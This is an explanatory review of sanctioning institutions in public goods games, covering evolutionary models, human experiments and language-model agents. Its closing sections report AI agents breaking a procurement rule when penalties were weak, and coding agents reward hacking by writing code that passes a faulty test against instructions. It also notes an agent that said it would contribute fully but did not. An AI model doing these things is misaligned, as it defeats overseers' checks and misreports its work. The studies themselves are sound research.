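The model also assumes that the fund identifies every offender. With these payoffs, catching more than 61% of free riders and more than 25% of non-payers would be enough to deter players who compare average earnings. Below 61%, free riders would earn more than fund payers. Sigmund and colleagues don't model punishment of contributors, and they acknowledge that they don't explain who sets up or supervises the fund.

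### Why players need to be able to leave

If everyone has to play, free riders take over under either kind of punishment. A lone fund payer among free riders spends 1.7 and gets nothing back, and its fines reach only the few players in its own group, so nobody copies it.

The option to stay out lets the population escape free riding. Abstainers earn 1 and free riders who meet only each other earn 0, so players gradually leave the game. A fund payer who then appears has nobody to play with and earns 1, the same as everyone else. If a second one appears by chance, the two earn 1.3 each whenever they meet, and others start to copy them. Cooperation can start among a few volunteers because the free riders have left.

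But abstainers differ from the fourth agent in the database example because they give up the public good, while the fourth agent keeps using the corrected records. If an outsider in this model still received its share of the good, it would earn at least 3 in a population of fund payers who earn 1.3, and staying out would spread just as free riding does. The fund also fines everyone who plays, including those who never agreed to it. So the model explains how an institution that can exclude or bind outsiders can arise without a sense of fairness, but a partial institution can't do either.

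### Many local institutions or one global one

Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2013) make the main theoretical case for partial coverage in *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons*. They model climate agreements with a collective-risk game, in which players contribute to avoid a disaster.

In their main example, 100 players form random groups of four. Each player has 1 unit and can contribute 0.1 of it. If at least three of the four contribute, everyone in the group keeps what they have left. Otherwise, they all lose everything with a probability r, which represents the risk of disaster as the players perceive it. Some contributors pay another 0.03 towards an institution that fines free riders 0.3. Vasconcelos and colleagues compared two versions of it:

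- **A global institution** forms if at least 25 of the 100 players pay. It fines every free rider in the population.
- **A local institution** forms in a group if at least one of its four members pays. It fines every free rider in that group and nobody else.

In both versions, a quarter of the players covered must pay. The table shows the average share of groups that met their target over the long run.

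| Risk of disaster | Global institution | Local institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05% | 56.6% |
| 0.5 | 95.3% | 97.6% |

The type of institution hardly matters at the higher risk, because most groups cooperate even without one. At the lower risk, local institutions greatly increase cooperation, while the global institution has almost no effect.

The reason is that a global institution fines nobody unless enough players pay for it. With 24 payers it is still below that threshold, so the payers get nothing for their money and other players have no reason to copy them. Local institutions work with fewer payers. If 13 players pay, a free rider has about a 35% chance of meeting at least one of them in its group, so its expected fine is just over 0.10. That is more than it saves by not contributing, even without counting the risk of disaster.

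The global institution is also more likely to collapse than local ones. If random switching brings the number of payers above 25, free riders soon disappear. The payers then earn 0.03 less than contributors who don't pay, and their numbers slowly fall. When they drop below 25, all fines stop at once and free riders return. With local institutions, a fall in the number of payers leaves some groups unprotected, but others keep their protection.

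In Vasconcelos and colleagues' model, neither institution can fine contributors who don't pay for punishment, so those who pay always earn slightly less than those who only contribute. Random switching between strategies keeps bringing payers back, and more of it helped both kinds of institution. In the earlier model, random switching hurt peer punishment because it disrupted the near-complete cooperation the population started with.

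Part of the advantage of local institutions comes from small group size. When an institution needs funding from a quarter of the group, one volunteer in a four-player group can set it up alone. Larger groups need several players to fund it at once, and if a group grew to include the whole population, its local institution would be the global one. In further calculations, local institutions kept a clear advantage across a wide range of group sizes, but Vasconcelos and colleagues stress that small groups work best. They note that the Western Climate Initiative began with a few American states and later took in members from Canada and Mexico, and they warn that such growth makes cooperation harder.

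A more serious limitation is that each group in the model succeeds or fails alone. A group without an institution doesn't benefit from a neighboring group's, so nobody can free-ride from outside, and no member of a covered group can refuse to be bound. The model therefore supports dividing a large problem into small ones and fully enforcing the rules in as many of them as possible. Four agents who share one database can't divide their problem this way, and neither can countries that share one atmosphere, since emission cuts in one bloc benefit all the others. If benefits spread across groups, players would again have a reason to let other groups contribute instead.

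### When punishment costs more than it gains

As in the experiments with people, punishment can raise cooperation and still leave a population worse off. In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) looked for the amount of punishment that maximizes total earnings minus what the institution spends. Their players also imitate each other, but an outside authority does the punishing, so no player has to volunteer to pay for it.

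If the authority spends 1 unit to take 0.6 from a defector, total welfare falls by 1.6. The punishment is worthwhile only if it makes enough players start cooperating. Nguyen and colleagues proved that when imitation is strong, the best amount to spend is either zero or close to the amount that just cancels the gain from defecting. In one example, a cooperator gives up 0.2 to give its partner 5, and the best amount is about 0.42 per defector. They chose this unusually high 25-to-1 benefit-to-cost ratio because at less extreme ratios the best amount was often zero.

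Rewards usually produced more welfare than punishments, since money spent on a reward goes to somebody. In a population of 100, if rewards and punishments are equally efficient, rewarding cooperators produces more welfare than spending the same amount per head on punishing defectors, as long as at least 9% of the money takes effect.

However, this measure of welfare is biased against punishment because it adds up welfare only while the population contains both cooperators and defectors. Once everyone cooperates, punishment by an outside authority costs nothing, whereas rewards would still have to be paid. Counting this period could justify more punishment, especially in populations where full cooperation lasts.

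### Agents that learn from their own rewards

A reinforcement-learning agent tries different actions and gradually favors those that have brought it more reward, rather than copying its neighbors. This makes the second-order problem harder to avoid, because an agent that gives up reward to punish can learn to stop.

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) got such agents to cooperate through peer punishment. In their public goods game, five agents each decide whether to contribute 1 unit, which returns 0.6 to every agent. Contributing therefore costs an agent 0.4, so a fine of just over 0.1 from each of the other four should be enough to make contributing worthwhile. In practice, the agents cooperated fully once the fine reached 0.3, even if imposing it cost the punisher as much as 1.4. With a fine of 0.2, they cooperated fully only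 if punishing cost 0.4 or less.

These agents learn for themselves what counts as an offense. Each one first trains a neural network to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt it most, and then punishes those actions. The results depend heavily on this network. In one test, two agents collect colored coins, and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its color. The pair earned 24.6 points with the trained network and 0.01 with an untrained one.

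But a fixed rule decides when the agents punish. Although they punish less if punishment hasn't been reducing offenses, they can't learn to leave punishment to others, so the second-order problem never arises. When Tang and colleagues gave agents trained by other methods the option to punish, most failed to learn to cooperate.

In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023), five agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. They learn for themselves whether to punish, and they can punish cooperators as well as defectors. In one version, punishing a defector leaves the punisher 3 points worse off but improves its reputation, which can attract better partners. In another, the punisher comes out 2 points ahead, which removes the second-order problem by rewarding punishment directly. Punishment by agents outside the pair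 produced more cooperation than punishment by the partner, but lower total rewards. Both versions assume that everyone's reputation is public and accurate. If agents could spread false reports, punishing a defector might no longer attract better partners.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of one language model to work in teams of up to nine, giving each team a single shared reward. They tested the model at different stages of training in a public goods game it had not trained on. Without punishment, contributions peaked at 81% of the endowment, fell to 31% as training continued, and recovered only to 50–53%. When the game included a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. Training on a shared reward evidently didn't make the copies contribute reliably without enforcement. But Zarov and colleagues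 built the punishment stage into the game, so the copies never had to decide whether to have one.

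## Choosing between a group with sanctions and one without: people and language models

In an experiment that Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published in 2006, people chose in every round between a group whose members could punish and reward each other and a group without sanctions. At first 37% chose the group with sanctions, but 93% did in the last round. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues offered language models almost the same choice in 2025, some models nearly always chose sanctions and others mostly avoided them.

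### The Erfurt experiment

*Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes the experiment in detail. Eighty-four students at the University of Erfurt played 30 rounds in seven fixed populations of twelve. Each round had three steps.

1. All players chose a group at the same time.
2. Each player received 20 tokens and contributed some of them to their own group's pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among that group's members.
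3. Each player received another 20 tokens. In the group without sanctions, players simply kept them. In the group with sanctions, members saw what the others had contributed and could spend tokens on them. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and a token spent on punishment took 3 away.

If nobody punished, each member earned 52 tokens when everyone contributed everything and 40 when nobody contributed, whatever the size of the group. But the return on each contributed token, 1.6/n, again shrinks as the group grows. In a group of twelve, a member who kept all 20 tokens would gain 17.3, and the other eleven would have to spend six tokens between them on punishment to wipe out that gain.

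In the first round, players who chose sanctions contributed 12.7 tokens on average, and the others contributed 7.3. Nearly half of those who chose sanctions gave at least 15 tokens, and about three-quarters of these high contributors also paid to punish others. Punishment was expensive, and average earnings were 38.1 tokens with sanctions and 44.4 without. Free riders (players who gave 5 tokens or fewer) earned 30.2 with sanctions and 49.7 without.

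The best way to earn money in round 1 was to avoid sanctions and free-ride, and in round 2 more players did so. But contributions in the group without sanctions then collapsed, which left little to free-ride on. From round 5 on, high contributors in the group with sanctions earned more than free riders in the other group, so players moved to the group with sanctions. By the last round, those who chose sanctions were contributing more than 19 of their 20 tokens, and the few players left in the other group contributed nothing.

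The same people behaved differently in the two groups. Of the players who moved to the group with sanctions, 80% raised their contribution from one round to the next, and 27% went from giving nothing to giving everything. Of those who moved the other way, 71% cut their contribution.

Earnings can explain why people moved to the group with sanctions, but not why they punished others there, since a newcomer could avoid punishment by contributing fully and leave others to pay for punishing free riders. Yet 63% of players punished someone as soon as they switched to that group, which Gürerk attributes to a tendency to conform. Punishing also became cheaper as offenders became rarer. In the last ten rounds, high contributors who punished earned 98.7% as much as those who didn't. The second-order free-rider problem had nearly disappeared by then, but only because some players had paid for punishment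 when it was expensive. At least 15.5% of players were willing to contribute a lot and punish from the start.

In later experiments, Gürerk and the same two colleagues separated punishment from rewards. A group that could only punish did as well as the original one. A group that could only reward started out fairly cooperative, but contributions fell to low levels. This fits Oliver's point that punishment, unlike rewards, goes unused once everyone cooperates. People had to learn that punishment was worthwhile in the long run. When the experimenters told new participants how earlier groups had fared, more of them chose the group with punishment from the start, and they reached full cooperation sooner.

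### Seven more laboratories

In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the Erfurt experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Each laboratory ran twelve populations of twelve people, using the original software and instructions, translated where necessary. The researchers had registered their criteria for success in advance. In the last round, at least 75% of people had to choose sanctions, and a majority had to do so in significantly more than half of the populations. Contributions and earnings also had to be significantly higher with sanctions than without.

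| Laboratory | Chose sanctions, first round | Chose sanctions, last round | Contribution with sanctions, last round | Earnings with sanctions, last round | Earnings without sanctions, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bologna | 59% | 81% | 16.1 | 48.0 | 41.8 |
| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% | 18.9 | 50.6 | 42.0 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 14.4 | 42.6 | 41.3 |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% | 18.2 | 49.1 | 41.3 |
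| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 10.7 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 18.0 | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 19.8 | 50.1 | 41.2 |

Five of the seven laboratories met every criterion. Oxford missed the criteria for membership and earnings, and Warsaw missed only the one for earnings. The earnings gap in Warsaw was about as large as in Valencia, which passed, but it varied more between populations. Even in Oxford and Warsaw, people who chose sanctions earned about 3 tokens a round more after round 5 than those who didn't.

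People can meet these criteria without cooperating fully. In Valencia, members of the group with sanctions contributed barely half their tokens in the last round, but people without sanctions contributed almost nothing.

In every one of the new laboratories, more than half of the participants chose sanctions in the first round, so the strong initial aversion to sanctions in Erfurt may have been peculiar to the original 84 students. First-round earnings were again lower in the group with sanctions, by between 8 and 11 tokens across the new laboratories.

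The replication had to keep the original costs and population size, so it can't show how expensive punishment could become before people stopped choosing it. Lo Iacono and colleagues also caution against applying the result to places with different cultural traditions.

### The outsider no longer gets the public good

People in Amsterdam voted down most institutions that left somebody out, but an outsider there still received a full share of what the members contributed. An outsider in Erfurt received none of it, so the two sets of results don't necessarily contradict each other. The Erfurt arrangement is like the three willing database agents correcting a private copy of the records and not letting the fourth agent use it.

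The table shows how much this matters in a hypothetical case where eleven of the twelve players join the group with sanctions and contribute everything, nobody punishes, and the twelfth player stays out and contributes nothing. The first column follows the Erfurt rules. The second uses the same numbers, but the members' pool is shared among all twelve players, as in the institution formation game.

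| | Only members share the pool | Everyone shares the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the eleven members earns | 52 | 49.3 |
| The outsider earns | 40 | 69.3 |
| Everyone earns if the outsider joins | 52 | 52 |

Under the Erfurt rules, the outsider gains 12 tokens by joining, whereas it would lose 17.3 if everyone shared the pool. Partial exclusion can also make joining worthwhile. If an outsider could enjoy some of the members' good without reducing their share, staying out would be more profitable than joining only if it received more than 37.5% of what each member gets.

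Exclusion also removes the Amsterdam players' main objection to partial institutions, because in Erfurt, once the group with sanctions was cooperating, its members earned more than outsiders did.

No one could block the group with sanctions, because there was no vote. Two players were enough to start cooperating, and a player who joined alone earned 40 tokens, the same as in a group where nobody contributed. Members could still free ride by withholding tokens or leaving punishment to others, but the other members could at least punish those who withheld.

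The Erfurt result applies where members can keep the benefits to themselves. Lo Iacono and colleagues mention online marketplaces with ratings and international agreements, such as the United Nations climate convention, as institutions that people or countries join voluntarily. The result fits marketplaces well, because a buyer has to use the site to benefit from its honest sellers, but it fits the climate convention poorly, because countries outside it can still benefit, as with the Kyoto Protocol.

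### Language models make the choice

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues kept the Erfurt endowments, multiplier and costs of sanctions, but used seven agents and 15 rounds. All seven agents in a game ran on the same model. Each agent's prompt included an anonymous record of what everyone in both groups had done in the previous five rounds. The agents could not talk to each other.

Halving the number of rounds leaves less time to recover early losses, but 15 rounds should still be enough. In Lo Iacono and colleagues' recalculation of the Erfurt data, average earnings were about 6 tokens a round lower with sanctions than without before round 5, and about 6 higher afterwards.

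The table shows averages over all rounds. The first four models answer without extended reasoning, and the rest are reasoning models. OpenAI's o3-mini appears three times because users can set its reasoning effort.

| Model | Chose sanctions | Average contribution | Average earnings per round | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 45.7 | 0.05 |
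| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 41.4 | 0.50 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 39.8 | 0.60 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 43.5 | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 42.9% | 9.3 | 43.7 | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70.5% | 12.6 | 37.0 | 0.88 |

Each row averages five games, except those for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort. The researchers could afford only one game with each of these models, so those two rows could easily be unrepresentative.

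Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare Llama's 18.7 tokens with an average of 18.3 for people in Erfurt. The human average counts only players in the group with sanctions. Players outside that group gave 2.9 tokens, so an average over everyone would be lower, and the comparison understates how cooperative Llama's agents were relative to people.

All the models used more rewards than punishments, whereas people in Erfurt gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. GPT-4o agents almost never punished anyone. Contributions rose in the games with GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama, even though in the Erfurt follow-up they fell in a group that could only reward.

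### Did joining pay in itself?

If agents had to join the group with sanctions to receive the second 20 tokens, their choice would be weak evidence about enforcement. An agent could then have joined, spent nothing on sanctions and kept the extra 20 tokens, more than the 12 that full cooperation is worth. The paper's explanation of the game mentions the extra tokens only for members, so readers could easily conclude that outsiders did not receive them.

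The evidence indicates that agents outside the group with sanctions also received the endowment for the sanctioning stage. The paper's sample of the anonymous record includes one such agent with a payoff of 20 in that stage. One o1-preview agent also noted that agents who avoided sanctions and contributed nothing earned 40 tokens a round, which requires both endowments.

The average earnings confirm this. The o1-mini agents contributed 5.4 tokens on average and were outside the group with sanctions 72% of the time. They earned an average of 39.8 tokens a round, but could not have earned more than 28.8 if outsiders had received only the first 20 tokens.

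So joining did not in itself raise an agent's earnings, and from round 2 onwards the agents could see this in the record of everyone's earnings. What they believed in round 1 is less clear, because the paper's printed version of the main prompt omits the rules of the second stage. An alternative prompt, which presented the game as a community project, mentioned the extra tokens only for members. In a single game with this prompt, o1-mini agents still chose sanctions only 29% of the time, so even an apparent bonus of 20 tokens didn't attract them.

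### Four patterns of behavior

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the models into four patterns, according to how contributions changed over the 15 rounds.

The four models without extended reasoning became more cooperative. One Llama agent gave 10 tokens in the first round, 18 in the third and 20 by the sixth. It wrote that giving everything would maximize "the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". Giving everything does maximize the project's earnings, but not necessarily the agent's own payoff. With all seven agents in the group, an agent gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, so contributing raises its payoff only if it attracts rewards, prevents punishment or encourages others to give more. The agent did mention rewards and its influence on others, but some of the cooperation among these models may come from misunderstanding the game.

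The o1-mini agents became less cooperative. One of them chose the group with sanctions in round 1 to encourage contributions, and gave 10 tokens. The other members punished it so heavily that it finished the round with about −10.7 tokens. It then moved to the group without sanctions, contributed nothing and was still citing that experience in round 6. Free riders in Erfurt also did badly under sanctions in the first round, but this agent did far worse even though it had given half its tokens.

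People in Erfurt got past this stage because enough high contributors stayed in the group with sanctions to make it profitable. On average, only two of the seven o1-mini agents were in that group. Copies of one model may be especially likely to give up at the same time, although the study didn't compare them with mixed groups.

At low and medium effort, o3-mini hardly changed its behavior, and contributions stayed at around 10 tokens. At medium effort, every agent chose sanctions in every round of all five games. One of these agents contributed exactly 10 tokens in all 15 rounds. By round 15, it was explaining its choice of group by saying that everyone had always made the same choice, with stable results. None of these agents seems to have used the security of the sanctions to try for the higher earnings from full contributions.

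The remaining two models, o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, switched back and forth between cooperation and free riding. In round 4, one o1-preview agent left the group with sanctions for what it called a "stable payoff of 40 tokens". It later returned because members who contributed fully and rewarded each other were earning more. Near the end of the game, the same agent wrote that it would contribute all 20 tokens but contributed only 10, which shows that what an agent writes does not always match what it does.

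### What the agents wrote about their choice

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the agents' reasons into 15 types, allowing more than one type per explanation. The table shows what share of the agents' explanations for their choice of group included each type.

| Reason for choosing a group | Models that became more cooperative | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Economic reasons, such as earning more | 94.5% | 94.5% |
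| Encouraging cooperation | 83.1% | 28.7% |
| Gaining control over the game or other agents | 68.5% | 30.1% |
| Avoiding risk | 5.8% | 36.7% |
| Avoiding complexity | 0.4% | 27.3% |
| Free riding | 2.9% | 20.4% |

The cooperative agents and the o1-mini agents both nearly always gave economic reasons, so a wish to earn more doesn't distinguish them. The cooperative agents mostly expected to earn more by getting others to contribute. The o1-mini agents mentioned avoiding risk more often than free riding. But they sounded more calculating when they explained how much they would contribute, referring to equilibrium strategies or rational self-interest in 36% of these explanations, compared with 4% for the cooperative agents.

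These classifications depend on GPT-4o, which was also one of the models in the experiment. The researchers checked some of its work by hand.

### Why agents joined the group with sanctions

An agent may join the group with sanctions for reasons other than a preference for enforcement. Because the benefits stay within each group, even an agent that doesn't care about sanctions should go wherever it expects the others to contribute. Once six Llama agents are contributing fully in one group, the seventh earns more by joining them than by staying alone and contributing nothing. If the six had gathered in the group without sanctions, it would still make sense for the seventh to join them, but to contribute less.

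The results from GPT-4o-mini also suggest that sanctions weren't the main reason agents contributed. Its agents chose the group without sanctions 41% of the time, but contributed slightly more on average than those of DeepSeek and GPT-4o, which almost always chose the group with sanctions. GPT-4o's agents hardly ever punished anyone. The threat of punishment could have been enough to make them contribute, as it eventually was in Erfurt, but players there had first made the threat credible by punishing.

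Llama's choices didn't depend on how well punishment worked. Its agents chose sanctions 100% of the time in two single games with different rules, one where a punishment token took away only 1 token and one where agents had to spend 3 tokens to take away 3. They contributed at least 92% of their endowment in both games. Membership in the group with sanctions had already been 99.6%, so stronger punishment could hardly have raised it, but weaker punishment could have lowered it.

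The wording may also have played a part. The Erfurt instructions called the groups A and B and said that members of B could influence each other's earnings with positive and negative tokens. The agents' prompt kept the letters but added the names "Sanction-Free Institution" and "Sanctioning Institution". The community version called the groups "Independent" and "Accountable", which seems at least as suggestive. The models may also have learned about the Erfurt experiment in training. People who were told how earlier groups had fared were quicker to choose punishment, and a model trained on the original paper is in a similar position.

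Two further experiments would help separate these explanations. In one, both groups would have the same rules but only one would have "sanctioning" in its name, so any preference between them would come from the name or from following the crowd. In the other, the same models would play with no sanctions available, so researchers could measure how much sanctions change contributions.

### Do reasoning models avoid sanctions?

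The study is best known for its finding that reasoning models cooperate less. The four models without extended reasoning chose the group with sanctions 89% of the time on average, compared with 58% for the five reasoning settings. Average contributions ranged from 5.4 to 12.6 tokens in the reasoning settings and from 13.7 to 18.7 tokens in the other models.

But o3-mini, a reasoning model, was a clear exception to the averages. At medium effort it chose the group with sanctions more consistently than any other model, and at high effort it chose that group more often than GPT-4o-mini, which isn't a reasoning model. Later work sometimes omits this exception. For example, *PAVE* (2026), a paper about rule-breaking among simulated agents, says that reasoning models in the study systematically chose the group without enforcement.

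The three reasoning-effort settings of o3-mini come closest to a direct test of how reasoning affects cooperation, because they use the same model. As effort increased, average contributions rose from 9.3 to 11.1 and then 12.6 tokens. The share choosing the group with sanctions rose from 43% to 100%, then fell to 70%. Neither pattern suggests that more reasoning makes a model less cooperative, though the results for the high setting come from a single game.

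The comparison between reasoning models and the others has other weaknesses. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI and differed from the others in much more than reasoning, and the researchers did not test the same model with reasoning switched on and off. Their additional tests, which varied the multiplier, the endowment and the punishment, used only Llama and o1-mini, the most and least cooperative of the nine models. Llama remained cooperative and o1-mini mostly remained a free rider. Even with a multiplier of 2.5 instead of 1.6, which makes cooperation more valuable, o1-mini agents contributed only 1.4 tokens and chose sanctions 12% of the time. These results show that the two models differ reliably, but not that reasoning is the cause.

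Avoiding sanctions was also not clearly a mistake. At high effort, o3-mini agents contributed more than twice as much as o1-mini agents but earned less, 37.0 tokens compared with 39.8. The o3-mini agents would have earned about 47.5 tokens if nobody had punished, so punishment must have reduced their earnings by more than 10 tokens each per round. If everyone had contributed nothing, they would have kept the full 40 tokens, which is more than they earned.

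Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that models that chose the group with sanctions more often generally earned more. Across the nine rows of the table, the correlation is about 0.5, which could easily be chance with so few models. GPT-4o earned the most by joining the group with sanctions and then hardly ever punishing.

### Newer models

These results come from outdated models. All of them date from 2024 except o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025, and the researchers ran the games between January and March 2025. Nobody seems to have given 2026 models the same choice between groups, so the evidence on newer models comes from different games.

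The gap between reasoning and other models may have narrowed. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defected in single-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning. But an agent in such a dilemma has no later rounds in which to benefit from cooperating and no other group to join. Newer models might also have good reason to avoid sanctions, because the option to punish lowered final contributions in four of nine models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026).

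The stag hunt provides more evidence on the role of caution. Zarov and colleagues also used this game to test copies of the model they had trained on shared rewards. Players earn the most if they all choose the stag, but each can instead take a smaller, guaranteed payoff. After an early point in training, the copies chose the stag less and less often. Their explanations grew from about 700 to 1,100 words per agent, and the share that mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% to between 96% and 100%. Openly self-interested language did not become more common. The agents therefore cooperated less as they reasoned more, but their stated motive was caution.

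Choosing between the two groups involves a similar gamble. An agent that joins the group without sanctions and contributes nothing is certain to earn at least 40 tokens. One that joins the group with sanctions and contributes everything can earn 52 if the others do the same, but much less if they free-ride or punish it. A cautious agent could turn down this gamble without wanting to exploit anyone, as the o1-preview agent seems to have done when it left for its "stable payoff".

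*The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) studies a related choice among 30 language-model agents. Agents can volunteer to lead a group, and the others can join a leader or leave. An agent that leaves cannot rejoin immediately. In one starting condition, all 30 agents start in one group under a randomly chosen leader. The leader, or center, may exploit its members, so the agents must weigh the benefits of a shared authority against the risk that it will abuse its power. In the Erfurt game, the risk came from the other members, any of whom could punish someone who had contributed fully.

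## How language models punish, respond to punishment and judge unequal outcomes

Agents that agree to be monitored and fined gain from it only if the fines make them contribute more. A partial institution can form only if its members accept that an outsider will earn more than they do. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested whether language models meet these two conditions, mostly in separate games. When the models could punish each other, they often contributed less. Whether they objected to unequal outcomes depended heavily on the task and the wording.

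### When agents can punish each other

The usual experiment on peer punishment adds punishment to the four-player game with a return of 0.4. The game lasts ten rounds, and after each one players can spend 1 token to take 3 away from another player. In the human results that Teo uses as a benchmark, punishment raised the average contribution in the last round from 3.0 tokens to 15.2.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* reports the same game with open-weight models (which anyone can download), all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The option to punish lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53% of the endowment. In the typical model, agents spent 2.5 tokens each per round on punishment. Each of those tokens destroyed three more, so punishment used up about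 10 tokens per agent per round, while full cooperation is worth only 12.

The models that spent the most on punishment also saw the largest falls in contributions (a rank correlation of −0.84 across eleven models). Punishment may have discouraged contributions, but models may also have punished more because contributions were falling. Contributions also had little room to rise, since even without punishment the median model contributed 79% of its endowment in the last round, compared with about 15% for people, and four models contributed at least 97%. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change. One of them, Qwen3-14B, was contributing only half its endowment, so the possibility of punishment evidently didn't make it contribute more.

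Teo's Qwen 2.5 models had more room to improve, but their contributions fell slightly at every size.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Last-round contribution without punishment | Last-round contribution with punishment | Extra punishment received per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
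| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

At three of the six model sizes, agents punished high contributors more than low ones (a positive number in the last column), which makes contributing even less attractive. If the 0.62 is in punishment points, each of which removes 3 tokens, an agent running on the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost about 1.9 tokens in punishment for each extra token it contributed, on top of the 0.6 it always loses by contributing one. Only the largest model clearly directed its punishment at low contributors, and even with that model, contributions didn't rise.

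Some people also punish high contributors, often to get back at those who punished them. Teo found almost no connection between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. At two of the three model sizes, agents punished high contributors even in the first round, when they had no earlier punishment to avenge. But the first-round pattern was reversed at 7 billion parameters, and Teo regards the whole finding as unstable.

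The prompts in Teo's appendix, which agents read before deciding how much to contribute, don't mention punishment. If agents in the punishment games read the same prompts, they could have noticed punishment only as an unexplained drop in their earnings, which is a poor deterrent.

The word used for the sanction also affected contributions, though not in a consistent direction. With the 14-billion model, last-round contributions ranged from 5.9 tokens when the prompt called the sanctions "points" to 10.7 when it called them "punishment". That difference is more than twice the effect of adding the sanction in the main comparison, which used the word "deduction". With the 7-billion model, calling the sanction a "fee" brought contributions to 16.0, slightly above the level without any sanction, so the finding that punishment never helped depends partly on the word Teo chose.

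### When a manager does the punishing

Central punishment has done better. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, one of five agents is a manager who sees every contribution and can spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishments and up to 10 more on rewards. Any contribution counts as cooperation. Groups of Grok 3 agents cooperated 16% of the time without a manager and 100% of the time with one.

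But the managed groups could also exchange messages, which the unmanaged groups could not. With messages and no manager, Grok agents cooperated 95% of the time. Qwen Plus agents' cooperation rose from 0% to 62% with messages alone, and was between 56% and 76% with a manager as well. Most of the improvement in both models therefore seems to come from communication.

Groups that mixed models from different companies allow a fairer comparison, because they could exchange messages whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, all six mixes cooperated at least 99% of the time. Without one, cooperation was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in the five mixes that included Qwen, and half a point lower in the mix that didn't. This is fairly good evidence that enforcement can help language-model agents when some of them would otherwise defect, although rewards may explain part of the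 difference and each mix played only five games. Because the manager had power over everyone, the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have volunteered to be managed.

### When the fine is too small

With some language models, a fine too small to deter anyone can be worse than no fine, though in theory it should make no difference. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) set up twelve models as purchasing assistants and told them to keep costs down. A regulation required them to buy from environmentally certified suppliers, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

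When the prompt stated the rule as a command and didn't mention a fine, ten of the twelve models always complied. When the prompt also included a $2,400 fine for violations but said audits were unlikely to catch them, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4. Five models still complied every time. When the fine was large and likely, Gemini again complied every time.

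In 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported a similar effect in people. After some day-care centers introduced a fine for picking children up late, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. A weak penalty could therefore leave a group of agents worse off if they already contribute voluntarily.

Learning what had happened to others also affected compliance. When the penalty was weak, telling the assistant that another company had been fined raised compliance from 8% to 92% with Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% with Gemini. News that another agent had escaped an audit tended to lower compliance, but the drop was statistically clear in only two models.

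### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how agents respond when a teammate breaks a rule. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the answer the test expected. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most running on GPT-5.6 Luna.

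When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could see a record of their teammates' work, and 94% of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Many agents still cheated after another agent's cheating had been caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated as well. In another, a note in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a teammate's cheat and that the teammate had been penalized. The note reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. It didn't specify how large the penalty was or whether the agents reading it would face the same one.

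Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat looks like permission, and it shows other agents how to pass the test. Rejecting the cheat removes the apparent permission, but other agents can still see the method.

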